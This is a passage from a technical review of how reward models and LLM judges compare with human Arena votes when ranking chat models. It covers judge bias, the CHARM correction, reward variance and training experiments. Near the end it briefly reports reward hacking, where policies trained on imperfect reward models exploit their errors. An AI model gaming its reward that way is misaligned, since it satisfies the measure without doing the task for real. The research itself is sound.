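Han and Kim then tested how many verdicts a judge needs to match the voters' preference. They took the 23 pairs in which voters preferred one chat model at least 60% of the time and drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair. A judge converged on a pair if, for at least one sample size, at least 95% of its samples favored the voters' choice. Human votes converged on all 23 pairs, though eight pairs took 50 votes or more. Haiku and Flash-Lite converged on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts, so their verdicts were less noisy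 than single votes. Sonnet failed to converge on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

As with the bias d, more verdicts can't correct a judge that favors the wrong model. Suppose voters prefer model A 60% of the time, but the judge would pick it only 45% of the time in the long run. A sample of 25 verdicts would still put A ahead 31% of the time by luck, but that chance falls to 13% with 100 verdicts and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

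Luna fits this description. It gave Anthropic's three chat models, which voters had ranked last, a win rate about 25 percentage points higher than voters did. A difference that large can reverse most comparisons between those three models and the other six, regardless of the number of prompts.

The evidence against Opus and Sonnet is weaker, because each contradicted the voters on only two clear pairs. On the other pairs they missed, their win rates were too close to 50% to call. A larger sample might have settled some of these correctly, although a judge that prefers the better chat model only 52% of the time would need about 1,700 verdicts to converge.

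These pairs were not especially close, either. A 60% win rate with ties left out corresponds to roughly 50 to 70 Arena points, depending on how ties count. That is wider than the gap between first and twenty-second place in November 2026. A judge that fails on such pairs is unlikely to rank the current leaders correctly. But the study mostly shows that poor judges miss clear differences, and it doesn't show how quickly a good judge gets worse as the gap narrows.

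The study also shows that a poor judge is hard to spot without human votes. A user might check one judge against another from a different company. Haiku and Luna reached the same significant conclusion on only 8 of the 23 clear pairs, and 7 of those conclusions were right. Requiring the two to agree removed most of Luna's errors, but it left 15 pairs undecided, almost all of which Haiku alone had judged correctly. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong.

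### Replies to the critics

The chat models in some close pairs may not really differ in quality. Suppose the human ranking puts close pairs in the right order only 75% of the time. A perfect reward model would then agree with it on 75% of those pairs and get a tau of 0.5. Such errors in the human ranking probably account for some of the low correlations in translation and summarization. They are a much weaker explanation for the results of Gao and colleagues, who kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes, though this also excluded the very closest pairs.

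Correlations don't always fall steadily as the systems get closer. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) started with ten story-writing systems and removed the weakest one at a time. For four of their six criteria, the metrics' correlations with human ratings first fell and then rose again as the number of systems fell toward four. This is weak evidence, because correlations over four systems vary widely and the paper plots absolute values, so a strongly negative correlation would also look like a recovery.

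Tau is also imprecise with only nine chat models, because each misordered pair lowers it by 0.06. The median judge in Han and Kim's study misordered six pairs, and three would have been few enough to confirm the prediction. Every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors could have produced, so the rankings alone can't prove bias. The evidence for bias comes from the judges' preferences for particular companies' models. Luna's poor result may be partly due to running with reasoning turned off.

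A better reply is that Haiku and Flash-Lite, both small, cheap models, matched the voters on nearly every clear pair, so automatic judges can do this task. The larger Opus and Sonnet did worse, which suggests that a judge's match with voters' tastes matters more than its general ability. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this. If so, reward models trained on Arena votes would have an advantage.

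Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking as a whole. Under the Bradley–Terry model, either result is almost equally likely when two competitors are close, so one wrong verdict is weak evidence of a faulty judge, much weaker than a wrong verdict on a wide pair. In their simulation, judges that all agreed with 60% of human choices produced rankings of very different quality, and the worst rankings came from judges that made their errors on wide pairs.

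Small language models also ranked school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 9% of the closest pairs when the order of the texts was reversed, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

This is a good defence of imperfect judges when the goal is a broad ranking. But it also supports the critics' main point, because a judge that is almost entirely undecided on close pairs can have nearly the same correlation as a much more consistent one. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when ranking leading models of similar quality.

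### The missing test of trained reward models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested trained reward models only on chat models with similar ratings. *CHARM* (2025) compared reward model scores with Arena ratings, but for chat models of widely varying strength. The best evidence still comes from Frick and colleagues, whose 13 reward models each misordered between 15 and 60 of the 190 pairs among 20 strong chat models. These totals don't show how far apart the misordered models were. The best reward model's 15 errors could all have been among the 19 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which would be worse than chance for those pairs, or they could have been spread over wider gaps.

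Frick and colleagues also reported that when the two answers in a vote were similar, all 13 reward models stayed within about 2 percentage points of their overall accuracy. This is mildly encouraging, but chat models of very different quality can give similar answers, and two equally good chat models can answer very differently.

Arena's test of AutoEval comes closest to what is needed, but its accuracy figures cover only pairs more than 10 or 15 points apart, which leaves out the closest pairs. Frick and colleagues have published their data, including which chat model wrote each answer, so other researchers could run a first independent test without collecting new votes by calculating tau for the close pairs alone.

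## The case that reward models favour particular chat models

When a reward model can't distinguish two chat models, its win rate stays close to 50%, and a careful user will notice. Model-specific bias, the d in the earlier formulas, is harder to spot. A reward model that scores one chat model's answers higher than human preference warrants can produce a clear win for the wrong model. On this view, the direction of a reward model's errors matters more than their number. In the open reward models of 2024, this bias was often larger than the gaps between today's leading chat models.

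### What a constant bonus does

Suppose three hypothetical chat models, A, B and C, give answers that deserve average scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5. The reward model adds 0.3 to the score of each of B's answers because of something in their style.

| | Deserved average | Bonus | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

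B moves ahead of A, and C stays last. C would stay last even if it had received the bonus instead.

Using more prompts makes B's false lead look more certain without correcting it. If the difference between A's and B's scores has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, a false lead of 0.2 equals 2.2 standard errors with 500 prompts and 7 with 5,000.

The same thing happens with real metrics in machine translation. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, argue that a measuring stick should not change length with the object it measures. They studied XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 competition. An XCOMET score of 0.7 went with an average human rating of −5.2 for the best Chinese–English system and −10.2 for the worst. (Raters deduct points for errors, so the ratings are negative.)

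To measure the effect, they fitted one curve across all 15 systems to convert XCOMET scores to human ratings. They then subtracted each system's actual human rating from the rating the curve predicted.

| System | Human rating | Converted XCOMET rating | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT (1st) | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| GPT-4 (2nd) | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 |
| NLLB-Greedy (15th) | −6.57 | −4.58 | +2.00 |

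Human raters put Lan-BridgeMT ahead of GPT-4 by 0.21, but XCOMET underrated it by 0.33 more than GPT-4, so GPT-4 ranked above it. XCOMET overrated NLLB-Greedy by a much larger amount, but human raters had put that system 4.5 points behind the leader, and it rose only to twelfth. Some of these deviations are ordinary shrinkage, since any noisy metric makes weak systems look better and strong ones worse on a shared curve. Shrinkage alone wouldn't swap the top two, although the human gap of 0.21 may be partly chance.

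In *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024), the same group proposed a measure for comparisons with a winner. It subtracts one system's winning margin according to people from its margin according to the metric, then divides by the number of errors. Suppose people judge 300 pairs as 100 wins, 100 ties and 100 losses. A metric that turns ten of the losses into wins gives 110 wins and 90 losses. Its margin is off by 20 after ten errors, so its Favi-Score is 2, the maximum. A metric that makes ten such errors in each direction scores 0, because its margin is right despite twice as many errors. The score measures how one-sided the errors are but not how much they distort the margin, so a single reversed verdict in 300 would also score 2.

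### An overrated small chat model

In *CHARM*, released in April 2025 and revised in March 2026, Xiao Zhu and colleagues looked for this bias in reward models. They had five reward models score 24 chat models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, and compared each chat model's average score with its Arena rating. The ratings ran from 990 to 1285, and across that range all five reward models gave higher scores to higher-rated chat models.

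Some chat models scored far above the trend. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model further trained with SimPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its Arena rating was 1216, yet some reward models scored it above much higher-rated chat models. AlpacaEval's LLM judge also overrated it, giving it a 72% win rate against a fixed opponent and GPT-4o 58%, although Arena rated GPT-4o 69 points higher.

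The overrated models had preference tuning in common. Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 chat models in AlpacaEval's collection and found that many of the 60 with the highest average scores had only about 7 billion parameters but had gone through preference optimisation. They conclude that reward models favour a class of chat models, perhaps because of shared training methods or data. This is plausible, because a developer who picks training answers with one reward model trains the chat model to give answers that reward model scores highly, and other reward models trained on similar data will probably score them highly too. But most of the 228 have no Arena rating, so the claim that those models are overrated is a guess based on their size. Preference tuning also doesn't clearly set the favoured models apart, because the developers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 train on preferences too.

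### The Mismatch Degree

To put a number on the bias, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates for a pair of chat models. P is the win rate that the Arena ratings imply, and P̂ is the one the reward model's scores imply:

Mismatch Degree = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the result lies between 0 and 1. For example, a chat model rated 50 points below its opponent should win 43% of the time. If the reward model gives it an 80% win rate, the Mismatch Degree is (0.80 − 0.43) / 0.57, or about 0.65.

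With GPT-4o-mini as the opponent, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had a Mismatch Degree of 0.64 for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. The Arena ratings implied a win rate of 42% for Gemma, so the reward model must have given it about 79%. In Arena points, the reward model put Gemma 230 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini, while voters put it 57 behind. The error of almost 290 points is seven times the gap between first and twenty-second place in November 2026.

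For the same Gemma model without SimPO, the Mismatch Degree was only 0.16, so the extra tuning accounts for most of the mismatch. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.05. Even that means an error of 2.6 percentage points in the win rate, or about 18 Arena points, which would be enough to reverse the order of many pairs among the current leaders. However, with 805 prompts, chance alone could produce an error of that size.

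### Correcting the bias

*CHARM* is also the name of a method for correcting a reward model, which has four steps:

1. An overrated chat model and a reference chat model answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The method finds one offset to add to all the overrated model's scores, so that its win rate matches the one its Arena rating implies.
3. It relabels each pair, marking the answer with the higher adjusted score as the better one.
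4. It trains the reward model on these new labels.

Suppose the overrated model leads by 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 points on four prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these leads to an average win rate of 0.80. Adding an offset of −1.95 changes the leads to 1.05, 0.05, −0.95 and −1.45, which lowers the average to 0.43 and flips the last two labels. The method flips these labels because the overrated model's lead was smallest on those prompts, not because of any evidence about those two answers in particular.

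Zhu and colleagues tested the corrected reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs that differ subtly in quality and vary in style. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs with its own uncorrected labels. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's Chat portion.

| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Original | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
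| Skywork | 0.64 | 68.7% | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| GRM | 0.51 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 60.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

Skywork gained 5.2 points and BTRM, the least biased, gained only 0.2. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the Mismatch Degree shows which reward models need correction. The control weakens that interpretation, because BTRM lost 1.5 points when trained on uncorrected labels. The correction therefore improved BTRM by 1.7 points, about as much as it improved FsfairX and Mistral, and only Skywork clearly benefited more. The control does show that the gains came from the new labels, since extra training alone hardly helped. Averaged over all of RM-Bench, the gains were smaller, at 1.6 points for Skywork and 0.7 across the five reward models.

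BTRM's low Mismatch Degree may also make it look less biased than it is. The method calculates P̂ by averaging the win probabilities that the score differences imply. A reward model with a narrow range of scores always gets an average near 50%, so it looks nearly unbiased when the true figure is 42%.

The correction also improved the training of a chat model. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs that Skywork had labelled. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 72.1% to 74.5% when the corrected Skywork labelled the pairs, and to 72.3% when the original did.

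Training on human votes about other chat models didn't remove the bias. When Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork on a public set of 55,000 Arena votes instead, the Mismatch Degree fell only to 0.46, compared with 0.03 for their method, and the RM-Bench average dropped 9.5 points. They explain that such datasets contain too few votes on small research models like Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO.

### Bias across many chat models

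*CHARM* focuses on a chat model chosen because reward models overrated it. Gera and colleagues give a better idea of what is typical, because they measured the bias of each judge and reward model toward every chat model in their study. They calculated bias as the chat model's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to people, averaged over its opponents. If people give a chat model win rates of 60%, 50% and 40% against three opponents and the judge gives it 70%, 58% and 46%, the bias is 8 percentage points.

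Decisive judges exaggerate every gap between chat models, so under this simple version they seem biased in favour of all strong models and against all weak ones, even though the exaggeration does not change their ranking. Gera and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each judge's general exaggeration and count only departures from that curve as bias. For a reward model of about average decisiveness, the curve turns a human win rate of 60% into roughly 65%. If that judge gives a chat model with a 60% human win rate 70% instead, only about 5 of the 10 extra points count as bias.

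Some biases were common to most judges. Athene-70B, a chat model, got such a large bonus that many judges ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 came 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Because the judges share these biases, asking a second judge wouldn't catch them, and averaging several wouldn't remove them.

Gera and colleagues summarise each judge by its bias spread, the standard deviation of its bias over all the chat models. Across the 48 judges, those with a larger spread tended to rank the chat models worse, with a correlation of −0.56. Among the eight reward models, the spread ran from 7.6 percentage points for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B to 13.8 for Eurus-RM-7B, which was also the worst at ranking. URM, the best at ranking, had a spread of 8.5. The correlation for these eight, calculated from the published figures, is −0.88. Eight models is a small sample,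 and some correlation is inevitable because bias disturbs the ranking by definition, but bias spread still tracks ranking quality more closely than RewardBench accuracy does.

Between evenly matched chat models, 8 to 14 percentage points correspond to roughly 50 to 100 Arena points. A reward model with biases that large could not reliably order any two of the top 22 chat models of November 2026. Noise in the human win rates explains only a little of the spread. Gera and colleagues required at least ten votes per pair, and each chat model had about 33 opponents, so even at that minimum the average would be off by only about 3 percentage points.

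### Family resemblance

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it might favour answers from the language model it was built on, or from that model's relatives. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested this with 977 prompts and answers from eight chat models. Its reward models were built on models from the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families. Each ranked the eight answers to every prompt, and the paper compared the average ranks that different reward models gave the same chat model. Because all the reward models ranked the same answers, the quality of Qwen's answers can't explain why Qwen-based reward models would rank them higher than Llama-based reward models do.

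Malik and colleagues found that reward models in all three families favoured chat models from their own family by a small but statistically significant margin. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which included answers by Tulu models, also ranked Tulu's answers higher. The same-family effect remained when Malik and colleagues compared reward models with the same training data.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests a possible source of such a bias. It reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values expressed by the words they score highest and lowest. The same differences appear in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words before any preference training. This finding concerns values rather than the ranking of chat models, but it shows that a reward model can keep some of its base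 model's biases.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the language model whose style a reward model favours most is often unrelated to the reward model's own base model. They used 4,800 answers and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer, they calculated the probability that each language model assigned to it, compared with the other nine. An answer is in Qwen2.5-7B's style, for example, if that model assigns it an unusually high probability. They then correlated this measure with the scores of five reward models. The table shows some results for three of them. Two come from Skywork and differ only in their base model, while the third uses DeBERTa, an older kind of network.

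| Style of | Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The two Skywork reward models have nearly the same preferences, although they are built on different model families. The one built on Qwen3-8B favours the style of Llama-3.1-8B over that of its own base model. All five reward models had their highest correlation on Qwen2.5-7B. Family is also too coarse a category, since the Llama-based Skywork model rewards the style of Llama 3.1 but penalises that of Llama 2.

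These correlations don't prove unfairness, because the method doesn't hold quality constant. Llama 2 is an old model, and answers in its style may be worse. The effects are also modest, explaining about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average and 4–16% for the most affected styles. But Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the bias is hard to correct. Subtracting a single direction from a reward model's internal state reduced its length bias but worked less well on its sensitivity to model style.

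These results show that family preference is a real but secondary concern. Avoiding reward models from the same family as one of the chat models being compared is an easy precaution, but it wouldn't have prevented reward models built on Llama and Mistral from overrating Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO.

### How far the bias depends on Arena being right

*CHARM* and Gera and colleagues both treat Arena's votes as the truth, so any error in those votes would look like bias in the reward model. This objection fails for the largest biases, because Arena's ratings would have to be wrong by hundreds of points for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO to be as good as Skywork's scores implied. The objection is much stronger for small biases, because Arena's own ratings shift. Its gap between that model and GPT-4o-mini narrowed from 57 points to 38 between two dates. When a reward model and Arena differ by 20 points or less,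 comparing them cannot show which is wrong, and most of the gaps between current leaders are that small.

Zhu and colleagues repeated their correction with the newer ratings and got almost the same RM-Bench average, 71.4% instead of 71.5%. This shows that small changes in the ratings have little effect on the corrected average, but not that the ratings are right.

Both studies also compare scores on one set of prompts with votes on another. A chat model that happens to be good at AlpacaEval's prompts would appear overrated even if the reward model were perfect. Skywork's Mismatch Degree for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO varied widely with the kind of prompt, from 0.32 on maths and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. A single offset ignores this variation, and using separate offsets for six kinds of prompt raised the RM-Bench average by a further 0.9 points.

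A correction fitted to known chat models may not work for a new one. The correction moved Skywork's win rates for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which were not used to fit it, closer to those implied by Arena. This is encouraging, but neither is a small preference-tuned model, the kind that reward models overrate most. Calculating a new chat model's own offset requires human votes on that model, and once those are available, the reward model is less necessary.

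Bias need not be large for new chat models, though. AutoEval's reported accuracy implies a bias of roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 8 to 14 points for the 2024 reward models. Training on Arena's own votes probably explains much of the difference.

Developers often face a harder case than Arena does. They want to know whether a new version of a chat model is better than the last, and they may have trained the new version to score well on the same reward model they use to compare the two. That training will have rewarded any habit the reward model overrates, which inflates the new version's score. Using a different reward model for the comparison helps only to the extent that the two reward models don't share biases.

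## The case that ranking chat models is the wrong test

A reward model's bias toward one chat model can ruin a comparison between chat models, but it may do no harm in training. When a developer trains a chat model, the reward model scores only that model's answers. It has to separate the better answers from the worse ones, but it never has to rank GPT-4o against Claude. On this view, ranking many chat models tests a skill that the main use of reward models doesn't require.

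### Why a constant bonus cancels

The training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) shows this clearly. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm converts each answer's score r into an advantage. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, give the formula:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

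Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the reward model scores every answer 0.3 higher because of the policy's style, the group mean also rises by 0.3, so the advantages don't change. The same bonus put model B ahead of the better model A in the earlier example.

The opposite failure is also possible. A reward model that has only learned to recognise which chat model wrote an answer could give every answer from the strongest chat model a 5, every answer from the next a 4, and so on. It would rank the chat models perfectly, with a tau of 1, but it would give all the policy's answers the same score, so the policy would learn nothing.

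Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the two skills go together.

### PPE's training experiment

Frick and colleagues trained chat models with nine of the reward models in PPE and let Arena's visitors judge the results. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena, 16 times each. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.

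They then trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine sets of pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones and needs no further scoring. The nine resulting chat models and three standard Llama models competed only with one another, and visitors cast 12,190 votes on them over six days in September 2024.

| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Change from the original Llama | Arena score |
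|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +11 | 1189 |
| *None (the original Llama)* | 0 | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 1172 |

Athene-RM-70B raised Llama's score by 38 points, while the last four reward models made no clear difference. One of those four, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had ranked PPE's 20 chat models better than any other reward model. InternLM2-7B-Reward had ranked them far less well but added 26 points.

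Frick and colleagues then checked which measures of a reward model predicted these results. Pairwise accuracy on human votes did best, and they report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the results. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between a reward model's ranking of chat models and the human ranking predicted almost nothing, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it counts every pair of answers, whereas a ranking reduces thousands of judgments to 20 positions. Accuracy on the prompt categories where a reward model was weaker predicted the results slightly better still, perhaps because a chat model in training can exploit any weakness.

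However, a correlation based on nine points is very uncertain. The standard way to find its margin of error is to convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + 0.77) / (1 − 0.77)) = 1.02

standard error = 1 / √(9 − 3) = 0.41

The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. With nine points, a correlation of 0 has an interval from −0.66 to 0.66. So accuracy could be a weak predictor and ranking ability a fairly good one. Frick and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, and the highest of many uncertain correlations is usually partly due to luck.

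The Arena scores span only 44 points, with 95% margins of error of about ±10 points. The votes clearly separate the top four reward models from the bottom four, but they provide little evidence about the order within each group. Each reward model trained only one chat model, so the margins don't include variation between training runs. The top two reward models are both versions of Athene, a project that four of PPE's nine authors worked on, so they aren't really independent data points.

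All nine runs also started from the same chat model and used an offline method, in which the reward model scores answers only once, before training. Frick and colleagues warn that reward models may need different qualities for online methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the chat model changes.

The experiment shows that a reward model can rank chat models very well but train one poorly. Skywork-Gemma's result, 43 points below Athene-RM-70B's, is enough to support that conclusion. The experiment doesn't establish which measure is best.

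### Reward variance

Accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that the distance between scores matters too. For a policy π and a prompt x, they define reward variance as

Var = average of (r(x, y) − m)² over answers y drawn from π

where m is the average score of the policy's answers to x. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write.

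Their main theorem concerns policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In its basic form, each update raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If all the scores are close to the average, the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

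(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem holds for both true quality and the reward model's own score, even if the reward model orders every pair of answers correctly.

In this invented example, a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time:

| | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
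|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Answer C | 1 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| Answer D | 0 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Reward variance** | | 0.0005 | 0.2 |

Suppose training can adjust each answer's probability separately. One update of the same size raises the probability of answer A to 25.2% with reward model 1 and 28.9% with reward model 2. Average true quality rises from 1.5 to 1.506 with the first and to 1.6 with the second. Reward model 2 puts B and C in the wrong order, but it improves the policy 16 times as fast.

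Razin and colleagues argue that multiplying reward model 1's scores by 20 wouldn't necessarily help, because training estimates each update from a few sampled answers, and larger scores amplify the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern. They report that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO, although that algorithm rescales scores automatically when it divides by the standard deviation, which seems to weaken the argument there.

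Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores four answers from chat model P at 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, and four from chat model Q at 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.7. It clearly ranks P above Q, with averages of 0.80 and −0.10. But its variance is 0.2 for Q and only 0.00005 for P, so it could train Q quickly and P hardly at all. A ranking of chat models wouldn't reveal this, because it uses only the averages. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can be better for training one group of policies and a second better for another group, even when all the policies start out equally good.

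### Testing the theory

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the reward models used the same overall scale, so none could have higher variance just because its scores were larger numbers. The table shows four of the six and ArmoRM.

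| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

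These correlations are even less certain than PPE's because they come from only six reward models. The negative correlation also depends heavily on the compressed reward model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow. They don't claim that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, because the policy learned to exploit their errors (reward hacking). More accurate reward models are usually less prone to this.

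The table's last two columns may be the critics' best evidence. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was the most accurate of the five on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. If accuracy on answers from other sources doesn't carry over to the policy's answers, the ability to rank other chat models may not either.

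A second experiment used four public reward models to train several small Pythia and Llama models, and no single reward model was best for all of them. The scores from RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every model trained, and they rose the most during training. The true quality of the responses didn't rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. High variance therefore speeds up training but doesn't ensure that training improves true quality.

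### Picking answers and training on them

The best reward model can differ between two uses, even when each involves a single chat model. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in best-of-n sampling and in PPO training. For best-of-n sampling, they generated 16 answers to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, and had 113 reward models each pick the best. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks, averaged over tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions.

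In the second test, the researchers trained the same chat model by PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the chat model averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. The table shows four of the runs. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
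| Built on Tulu, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, moderate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score picked the best answers but barely improved the policy in training. Nine Tulu-based reward models had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, yet their PPO results were all between 59.5 and 60.7. A very low benchmark score predicted a poor PPO result, but above a moderate level the score made almost no difference.

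Malik and colleagues attribute the poor result of the Llama-based reward model to lineage. All three reward models built on Llama Instruct ended between 54.5 and 56.4, although Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model. Two Tulu-based reward models trained on less similar prompts also did worse than the rest, at 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the finished model.

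This advice rests on a single policy and may apply mainly to PPO. PPE's experiment used DPO, and InternLM2-7B-Reward improved Llama by 26 points despite coming from a different model family. DPO uses the reward model only to choose between answers the original policy has already written, which is closer to best-of-n sampling than to PPO. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however little its scores vary.

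A smaller study, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), found weaker predictions for both uses. It measured how well six scalar reward models judged answers against individual users' wishes. The resulting ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-16 results and 0.37 with their PPO results. With six reward models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and an LLM judge graded its answers.

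### Similar benchmark scores, opposite outcomes

A reward model's accuracy can also fail to predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared RRM-32B, a generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general model acting as an LLM judge. Their accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train Qwen3-8B, and the rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight other benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

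Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with reference reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons failed this check in 59% of the cases where it chose the right answer, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to add bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

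Across all seven models tested as judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts with both the right answer and sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. RRM-32B's collapse accounts for much of that difference. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was a fair guide to training results for most judges but didn't predict RRM-32B's collapse. The stricter measure can't be applied directly to scalar reward models because they give no reasons, although they can learn the same shortcuts.

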